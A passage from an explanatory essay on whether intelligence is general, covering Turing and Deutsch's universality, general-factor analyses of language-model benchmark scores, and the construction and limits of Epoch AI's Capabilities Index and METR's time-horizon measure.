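A learner that favours simple patterns can therefore do well on a very wide range of real problems while doing badly on most conceivable ones. Legg and Hutter's measure relies on this preference by giving simple environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that measure because no finite system could perform well in every computable environment, but a system can get a score without doing so. The theorem does not refute Hassabis, who had already accepted that finite systems specialise, and it does not settle how wide a range of real problems one system can learn.

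### Specialists and a replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that because resources are limited, a system trained on more tasks gets less training on each. If a developer divides 100 hours of training equally among four unrelated tasks, each gets 25 hours. With 100 tasks, each gets one hour, and with infinitely many, each gets practically nothing. Their main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and owes its accuracy partly to a design specific to that problem. They do not expect a system that also folds laundry to predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does.

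This arithmetic assumes that the tasks have nothing in common, but an hour spent on algebra also helps with physics and accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and point out that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. They also grant that a broad system could match a specialist if it specialised internally, for instance by sending each query to a different part of its network. This is a large concession, because whether we count that as one general system or many specialised ones depends on where we draw the boundary, just as the same doctors could work in one hospital with fifty departments or in fifty separate clinics.

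Goldfeder and colleagues then test seven definitions of AGI and find each one infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to measure. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, appears twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess. "Inconsistent" mostly means that a definition uses the word "general" for something limited, such as the abilities of a well-educated adult. Such a definition would be consistent if it said "human-level" instead. The researchers argue that the wording matters because developers who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate them.

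They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This resembles Chollet's definition, but they reject his view that humans should be the benchmark.

Learning time seems to offer a unit of intelligence when the task and the standard are fixed. It gives a ratio scale, on which five hours is half of ten. But if one system learns chess faster and another learns tax law faster, their ranking depends on how much each skill counts, as it did with the test scores in algebra and law. Goldfeder and colleagues do not say how to weight the skills, because they leave open what makes a task useful. Speed alone also does not account for what a learner already knows, which Chollet's measure tries to correct for.

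SAI is also not much narrower than the definitions it is meant to replace. It covers "any task humans can do", although the paper's abstract mentions only the important ones. The difference is that an SAI system must be able to learn these tasks but need not perform them at the start.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer that advanced AI systems be diverse. They complain that language models which predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time dominate the field, and they hope that SAI will encourage a variety of specialised systems. This is advice to researchers more than a forecast. A single learner that adapted quickly enough to everything would still satisfy their definition of SAI, and every company could run a copy of it.

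### What a universal machine can do

Hassabis's argument depends on an idea of Alan Turing's from 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other whose description is written on its tape. A laptop with enough memory and time can therefore compute anything a supercomputer can, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper and time.

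The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim, most fully in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone or anything can understand. If an alien or an AI had an explanation that seemed beyond us, we could go through it step by step, using notes and computers to extend our memory and speed. All universal explainers would then be able to understand the same things, and would differ only in speed, memory and the ideas they hold.

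If Deutsch is right, advanced AI systems would have equal potential but could still be very different individuals, because universality doesn't make minds converge on the same beliefs, let alone the same goals. Two laptops from the same factory can compute the same things, but one may contain a novel and the other a company's accounts. Two historians who are equally able to understand the fall of Rome may spend their lives defending opposite theories of it.

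Deutsch's concept of reach does not provide a unit of intelligence either, because in his view it has no degrees above the threshold. A mind is either a universal explainer or it is not. Speed and memory do have units, so "1,000 times faster" makes sense, while "1,000 times the IQ" does not. But a chess player who thinks for 1,000 minutes is not 1,000 times more intelligent than one who thinks for one minute.

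The usual objection is that systems with equal reach in principle can still differ enormously in practice. Suppose a chess program performs a billion simple operations per move. A person who did them by hand at one per second would play exactly as well, but each move would take about 32 years. Kelly (2017) makes this point against the whole line of argument in *The AI Cargo Cult*, where he writes that forms of thinking are equivalent only "if you ignore time". The objection also applies to Deutsch's claim that only speed and memory separate us from an AI. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would do 114 years of thinking in an hour, and its rivals would gain little from being able to understand the results eventually.

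Running a program is also much easier than discovering it. A phone is a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, but it does not learn physics by itself. Deutsch agrees that this kind of universality is not enough, and adds that an explainer must be able to create and criticise new explanations. Nobody has worked out how to specify that ability in a program, so the claim that humans have it without limit remains a conjecture.

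Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run the first and print the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. If brains are Turing machines, there is a sequence like this for every brain too. The example is about as contrived as Leike and Hutter's rigged machines, and such a sequence is unlikely to come up in practice. Still, Hassabis would have to narrow "anything computable" to the things people and machines encounter, and he and LeCun would then be arguing about how wide that range is.

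Some critics think the appeal to computation fails much earlier. According to a principle named after Deutsch, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process, which would include a brain. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) considers this principle the strongest form of the case against its thesis that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems AGI would have to reproduce. But even if the principle is true, it shows only that a suitable program exists, not how to find it or how fast it would run.

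### A ladder or a loose cluster

Kelly, a writer and co-founder of *Wired* magazine, expects AI systems to be diverse for a different reason from Deutsch's. He thinks the material a mind runs on determines what it can do well in real time, so large silicon minds will not think like human ones. He also denies that intelligence is a single dimension, pointing out that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and that a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. He says people imagine a ladder with ants near the bottom and geniuses near the top, much as they once imagined fish evolving upwards into humans. Kelly instead compares minds to symphonies, which differ in melody and instruments as well as in loudness. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

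He concludes from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, but that does not follow. If one system is better than another at every task, it is ahead under any weighting of the tasks, however many dimensions there are. Multiple dimensions prevent a ranking only when each system is better than the other at something. The squirrel and the calculator are examples of this, but most adults are better than most toddlers at almost every intellectual task.

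The blogger Scott Alexander defends the ordinary concept of intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He claims only that intelligence is as real as strength, not that it is a single substance. When we say that Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, we mean that he would win at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and so on. One word can stand for all these abilities because they usually go together. "Strength" is still meaningful even though nobody can say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger if one boxes better and the other lifts more. Similarly, we can rank Einstein's intelligence above a toddler's without being able to rank it against Beethoven's.

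Alexander argues that the concept has also been useful to engineers. The "bitter lesson" of his title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that adding computing power and training data usually works better than building in human expertise. Larger networks with more data improved at many tasks at once. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-2 at the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Alexander expects still larger networks to surpass humans in many ways, though perhaps not all. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept Sutton's lesson, but maintain that a protein-folding system still benefits from working only on proteins, even as it needs less and less built-in knowledge of them.

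Alexander's loose cluster of abilities is enough for rough comparisons like the one between Einstein and the toddler. But it does not provide a scale with equal steps, and it depends on the abilities being correlated, which may be less true of machines than of people. Nearly all humans share the same basic abilities, including vision, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs. A language model and a self-driving car do not, and it makes little sense to ask which of them is more intelligent. The two parts of the SAT are also fairly similar, since both consist of written questions. If a football test had a written part and a practical part, human players' scores on the two would probably correlate, because people who play the game learn its rules. GPT-4 might have scored near the top on the written part, but it could not have taken the practical part.

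Abilities may also correlate for reasons other than shared equipment. Human brains use much the same kind of neuron throughout, so a person with slightly better neurons may be a little better at everything. Computing power and training data could affect AI systems similarly, because a developer who increases both tends to improve a model at many tasks together. Abilities should then correlate strongly among language models of different sizes, and much less across a mix of language models and cars.

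## The general factor in human and language-model test scores

Psychologists began studying correlations between mental abilities more than a century before anyone could study them in language models. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single latent variable, *g*, to explain this. Later researchers found the same pattern, called the positive manifold, across many cultures and sets of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two tests of human ability at about 0.45 to 0.50. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance.

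When researchers independently put together different sets of tests, the resulting *g* scores correlate at more than 0.95. People with higher *g* scores also tend to do better in education and at work, and to be healthier.

Krakauer distinguishes two things that people call *g*. Psychometric *g* is a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores. Psychological *g* is a real capacity that causes those correlations, such as the brain's processing speed, a particular network of brain regions, or Spearman's "mental energy".

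### Correlations without a common cause

The idea that a pool of small, unrelated skills could produce these correlations comes from Godfrey Thomson, who published it in 1916. Suppose there are 100 such skills, or elements, and each test score is the sum of a random 50. Two tests then share 25 elements on average. If each element has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 50. Only the shared elements make the two scores vary together, so their covariance is 25, and

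correlation = 25 / 50 = 0.5.

The number of shared elements will vary by chance, but nearly all pairs of tests will share between 20 and 30, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6. A psychologist would find a strong general factor in these scores, although a typical element matters to only half of the tests. Narrower tests would correlate less. If each drew on 20 elements, two tests would share 4 on average and correlate at 0.2.

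The close agreement between different sets of tests is also consistent with Thomson's theory. If two sets of 20 tests have no test in common, and each test again uses 50 random elements, then each element appears in about ten tests of each set. Both total scores therefore give the elements roughly equal weight, and they correlate at about 0.95.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities may start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. In a simplified version, each ability ends up at its own starting endowment plus a quarter of the other ability's final level:

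reading = *a* + ¼ × vocabulary
vocabulary = *b* + ¼ × reading

If the endowments *a* and *b* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, reading and vocabulary correlate at (2 × ¼) / (1 + ¼²) ≈ 0.47, again the usual figure for people.

An intervention might show which explanation is right. If processing speed causes *g*, increasing that speed should raise every score. If Thomson is right, training some of his elements should raise scores only on tests that use them. Under mutualism, teaching a child new words should also improve reading, but only after a delay.

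A general factor also describes how the members of a population differ, so no single person or model can have one. If every model in a group could write and none could drive, a factor analysis of the group would provide no information about driving. Gignac and a co-author proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should mean a positive manifold among AI systems rather than a level of ability. Under that definition, a population of weak models could have it.

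### One factor or three

The first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), seemed to count against a general ability. It used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors described them best: comprehension (33% of the variance), the prediction of ordinary text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

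The sample was small and uneven. Seventeen of the 29 models came from OpenAI or Cohere, and many were different sizes of the same model. The three factors also fitted the scores poorly, with a fit index of 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.90.

Ilić and Gignac studied many more models. They downloaded results for 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Across 12 tests, they found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a weaker one for reading and knowledge. The tests did not divide into the four broad abilities, modelled on human ones, that they had expected. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the human figure.

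They suggest that part of the gap comes from the length of the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so luck hardly affects its score, which raises the correlations. When they looked only at the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather similar to each other, since nine of the 12 came from one benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability.

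The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The method that Burnell and colleagues used divides the variance among several factors, which may correlate with each other, so it never reports how much a single component could take. This has a minimum that we can calculate from the average correlation. With 27 tasks and an average of 0.56, the first principal component must take at least

(1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 = 0.58, or 58%.

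So their data also contain a large general component, which the three correlated factors describe in more detail. Shops similarly sell some shirts as small, medium or large and others by collar and sleeve length. A single size is often good enough because long arms and thick necks tend to go together, but it does not fit everybody.

Ilić and Gignac do not decide whether their factor is intelligence (the capacity to solve new problems) or achievement (acquired knowledge and skills). Krakauer cites them as having settled on achievement, but their abstract leaves the question open. Their tests could hardly distinguish the two, because most cover school and university subjects that the models have read about in training.

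Later studies with newer models found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark correlated with this factor at more than 0.76. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how some fifteen benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, typically correlated at 0.79, and two from different categories at 0.68. A coding test therefore predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test would.

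### Release date, size and training data

These correlations would be stronger evidence for a general factor if the models had all been released at about the same time. Among children between 4 and 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age, but most studies of language models combine systems released years apart.

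Release date alone could produce a large general factor. Krakauer used 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. If it accounted for 60% on each, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, any two would correlate at 0.6 and the first principal component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68% of the variance. In Krakauer's data that component accounted for 90%, so something besides release date must connect the scores.

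One can also remove the influence of release date directly, by measuring how much better or worse each model is than the typical model released at the same time. Krakauer did this, as did *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which compared 96 model configurations. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), controlled for the number of parameters instead. It used 4,395 models and 19 tasks, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

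| Study | Influence removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | release date | first component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | release date | largest factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | number of parameters | average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In each case the general pattern weakens but remains strong. After correcting for size, Kearns's average correlation is about the same as the human one. These corrections may also remove too much. If there is a general ability and it has grown over time, some of the improvement at later dates is growth in that ability, so correcting for date removes that growth too.

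Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In a standard factor model, one factor accounts for 72% of the variance the tasks share. In Kearns's model, which includes the number of parameters, the two largest factors account for 41% and 36%. But that model also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns kept the curve and left out the number of parameters, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The curve therefore seems to have split the general factor, and including size made almost no difference. The curve a researcher assumes affects the steps of an ability scale, and apparently it can also affect the number of abilities.

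Shared training data is another possible source of the correlations. Language models learn from much the same internet text, which covers many subjects, so models that train on more of it, or learn more from it, would tend to score higher across subjects. For example, a developer who doubles the amount of web text gives the model more chemistry and more case law, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help with law. The correlations depend on these differences between models, because if all models had learned exactly the same things, their scores would not vary. This explanation is closer to Thomson's than to Spearman's.

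Correlations between benchmarks depend partly on which models are tested. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show higher correlations. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, but two tests could easily disagree about the order of models released within a few months of each other.

### Reasoning models and the fall from 92% to 64%

Krakauer avoids some of this by dividing the models into four periods and analysing each separately, using every benchmark except GPQA Diamond. The last period begins in September 2024, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 began to appear. These models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 64% in the last. Krakauer concludes that the general factor rose while all developers were taking the same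 approach, building larger models and training them on more data, and fell once they began to specialise.

Krakauer's eigenvalues for the second component need correcting. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance that a component accounts for. When each test has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues of four tests must add up to 4. In the last period, the first component's 64% is 2.56 and Krakauer gives 1.88 for the second, so these two alone add up to 4.44. The calculation probably standardised the scores by dividing by the number of models, *n*, and later divided by *n* − 1, which makes every eigenvalue too large by a factor of *n* / (*n* − 1). Correcting for this makes the values for the second and third periods match those in the paper's appendix.

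| Period | Models | First component | Second eigenvalue, published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| from September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The error inflates all the components equally, so it does not affect the percentages. The corrected value for the last period is still above 1, a common cutoff for keeping a component, because a component below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test.

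The small samples are a much bigger problem. The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because the scores of so few models will correlate by chance. The figure for the last period therefore can't show whether there was still a general factor, let alone how strong it was. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test, and calls the second dimension suggestive.

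The evidence is a little better for the two middle periods, which each have seven models and all five benchmarks. The share fell from 92% to 77% between them, but one unusual model can change the result a lot in a sample this small. Neither period had a second component larger than chance would produce.

Correlations between benchmarks could also fall without models becoming more specialised. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together, and a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions can determine which model comes first. The benchmark's correlations with others then drop, even if the models are as similar in their strengths as before. Tests hard enough that no model approaches full marks would help distinguish this effect from real specialisation.

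Krakauer has another argument for specialisation, which uses all 19 models. After he subtracts the first component from the scores, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations anyway. Subtracting a pupil's average from each of their marks in five subjects gives results that add up to zero, so a pupil who is above their own average in French must be below it in another subject. With five equally weighted tests, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25, even if no ability comes at the expense of another. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so −0.24 is no evidence of a trade-off.

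MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59 after the subtraction, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. These correlations suggest that some models are relatively better at hard, multi-step problems and others at routine ones, although 19 models is a small sample.

### Deep and contingent explanations

If the general factor is not just an effect of dates and samples, it could exist for two very different reasons, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve the model only by raising that ability. In a contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores rise together only because developers do all of that work, since customers want models that can do everything.

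Benchmark scores can look the same whether or not learning one subject helps with another. Suppose three developers have budgets of 10, 20 and 40 million dollars, and each divides its budget equally among mathematics, law and coding. Even if no learning carries over between subjects, the developer with the largest budget will have the best model in all three, and the developer with the smallest will have the worst. A factor analysis would find a single, very strong general factor, which in this case reflects the differences in budget.

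Some AI systems have been narrow and others more general. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis of its benchmark data to study the variation left after the general factor. The first component explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. That share is smaller than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included computer games, video and office work. Many models had not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

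The second component was small and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long job by itself, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

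Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one general ability were enough for all of them. But this is not conclusive either, because training on one industry's tasks might help with many others.

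Epoch AI suggests separating the two explanations by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that no model has been trained on, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. They should in a deep world but not in a contingent one, because no developer has worked on that ability. Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, though, because they don't know what it was trained on. There is also a selection effect, since a benchmark on which the best models do badly attracts more attention than one that confirms the usual ranking.

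Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test, though for a different purpose. They adapted three psychological tests designed for people: Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for either figure to be reliable. All three tests are well known, so the models were probably trained on text about them. Low scores on the picture version may also reflect difficulty processing images more than poor reasoning.

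An experiment would provide better evidence than any correlation. A developer could train some copies of a model further on mathematics alone, then test all the copies on law, translation and planning. If the mathematically trained copies improved at everything, that would be strong evidence against the contingent explanation. If they improved only at mathematics, that would count against the deep explanation but would not refute it, because the extra training might have taught them tricks for mathematics without improving the underlying ability.

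Burnell and colleagues' data contain a rough natural version of this. Some of their models had received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. These models tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). This training seems to have moved two abilities in opposite directions, which would be odd if developers could only raise or lower a single ability. However, the tuned models may have differed from the others in other ways. It is also not very surprising that a model trained to answer questions gets worse at continuing newspaper articles.

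In a deep world, progress in one area brings progress in the others, and the strongest future models should have similar ability profiles because developers cannot choose what their models are good at. In a contingent world, as Epoch AI points out, developers must pay for every improvement on every benchmark, so broad progress lasts only as long as the investment does. Profiles would then be similar only because companies want the same customers and compete on the same benchmarks, and a company that chose a different market could build a very different model.

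## Two scales in use: Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizon

When scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, a single number can summarise them fairly well, whatever causes the correlation. Two such numbers are often used to describe AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The time horizon, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Plotted against release date, the ECI of the best models rises in nearly a straight line, while their time horizon rises more and more steeply.

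People use both numbers to rank models and also to measure how fast AI is improving, but the second use requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal gains in capability. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If a company's best model gains 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, but each of the later points represents about half as much improvement, its progress has not sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

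### From benchmark scores to one number

A single benchmark can only compare models of a certain strength. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor GPT would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older and much easier test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore linked benchmarks of different difficulty through an item response model:

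score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, with ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

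| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points on Epoch's index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

Nobody can observe C, D or α, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. The estimates allow comparisons between models that have never taken the same test. For example, suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. Its capability is then 10 points above X's difficulty and 10 points below Y's, so Y is 20 points harder than X. If a second model has taken only X, a third has taken only Y, and both scored 50%, the third model is 20 points ahead of the second.

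The method needs enough models tested on several benchmarks, and there are not many. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve contain little information about capability.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which gave the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's number is 46% higher than Claude's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second,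 so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. For this reason, Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless and recommends comparing models with each other.

Epoch AI originally looked for one best value for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the switch to a method that gives a range of plausible values. The published ECI is the average of that range. The two anchor models have no range because Epoch chose fixed values for them.

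Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gap between Astra and Sol equals about three and a half months of progress at that rate. But the order depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics alone, but its 164 on software engineering alone is below Fable 5.1's 167.

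Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since reached the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. An employer therefore cannot tell from a record ECI whether a model is good enough for a particular job, though the ranking may still be correct.

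### The curve behind the units

The logistic curve in the formula is a link function, which turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI uses it because it is the usual choice, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this choice determines the size of the scale's steps. His essay is the most detailed criticism of both the ECI and the time horizon.

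We can see the effect with three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. The complementary log-log curve is another S-shaped link function, but it rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% quickly, and its mirror image does the opposite.

| Link function | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
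| Its mirror image | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |

The three models always rank in the same order. But the best model's lead over the middle one is 1.4 or 2.7 times the middle one's lead over the weakest, depending on the curve.

Enough data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess organisations switched their ratings from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks have too few scores, and too much noise near 0% and 100%, for a test like that. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the model explained 86.8% of the variance in scores instead of 86.4%.

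Lewis thinks this is a fairly minor problem because most reasonable curves give a similar overall picture. He also found that a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank, so a graph of ranks looks much like a graph of the ECI. This is reassuring about the order of the models, but rank is a poor measure of progress. If a company split one large improvement into a hundred small releases, its best model would climb a hundred places instead of one.

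A more serious problem is that the formula uses the same curve for every benchmark and only shifts or stretches it. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models. There is no particular reason for a programming benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark to have curves of the same shape.

Even if all the curves are logistic, a point has no definite meaning, because the slopes differ between benchmarks. Gaining 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21. If all the slopes were equal, 10 points would multiply the odds by the same amount on every benchmark. Chess ratings work like this, so a player with 100 more Elo points than their opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, whether both are beginners or grandmasters.

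Chess ratings can be converted to a ratio scale, on which a player with twice the strength has twice the odds of winning. But this scale measures odds, which are not quite what we mean by skill. The best chess programs almost never lose to humans, so their odds are enormous, but Lewis doubts that anyone would call them a million times better at chess. Much of their advantage comes from never making an obvious mistake. The gap between odds and skill is even wider for a mathematics test, because mathematics is not a contest in answering test questions.

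Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It sensibly cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. But impressiveness is hard to check. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were more impressed by the earlier one. They suggest that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable. If people's impressions depend on how often companies release models, we cannot use them to confirm that equal rises in the ECI are equal improvements.

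Ho and colleagues chose the simplest formula to see whether it would give useful results, and never claimed that one number captures everything about a model. The formula predicts scores quite well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This is good evidence that the index is a useful summary, but the straight line gave different steps and predicted the scores equally well.

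### Measuring models in human working time

METR's time horizon is easier to understand than an ECI of 166. METR has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

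Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. This is almost the same formula as the ECI's, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty with a clock instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

A model has a 50% chance of success on a task exactly as long as its horizon. For example, if a model has a four-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, it has a 33% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. For a 99% chance, the task would have to be shorter than two and a half minutes. These task lengths are not the time the model itself takes. A model might spend ten minutes on a four-hour task, whether it succeeds or fails.

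Lewis cites 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon depends on how the curve continues past the longest tasks, where there is little or no data.

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgment. When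 METR asked the models to design new tests for AI models, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

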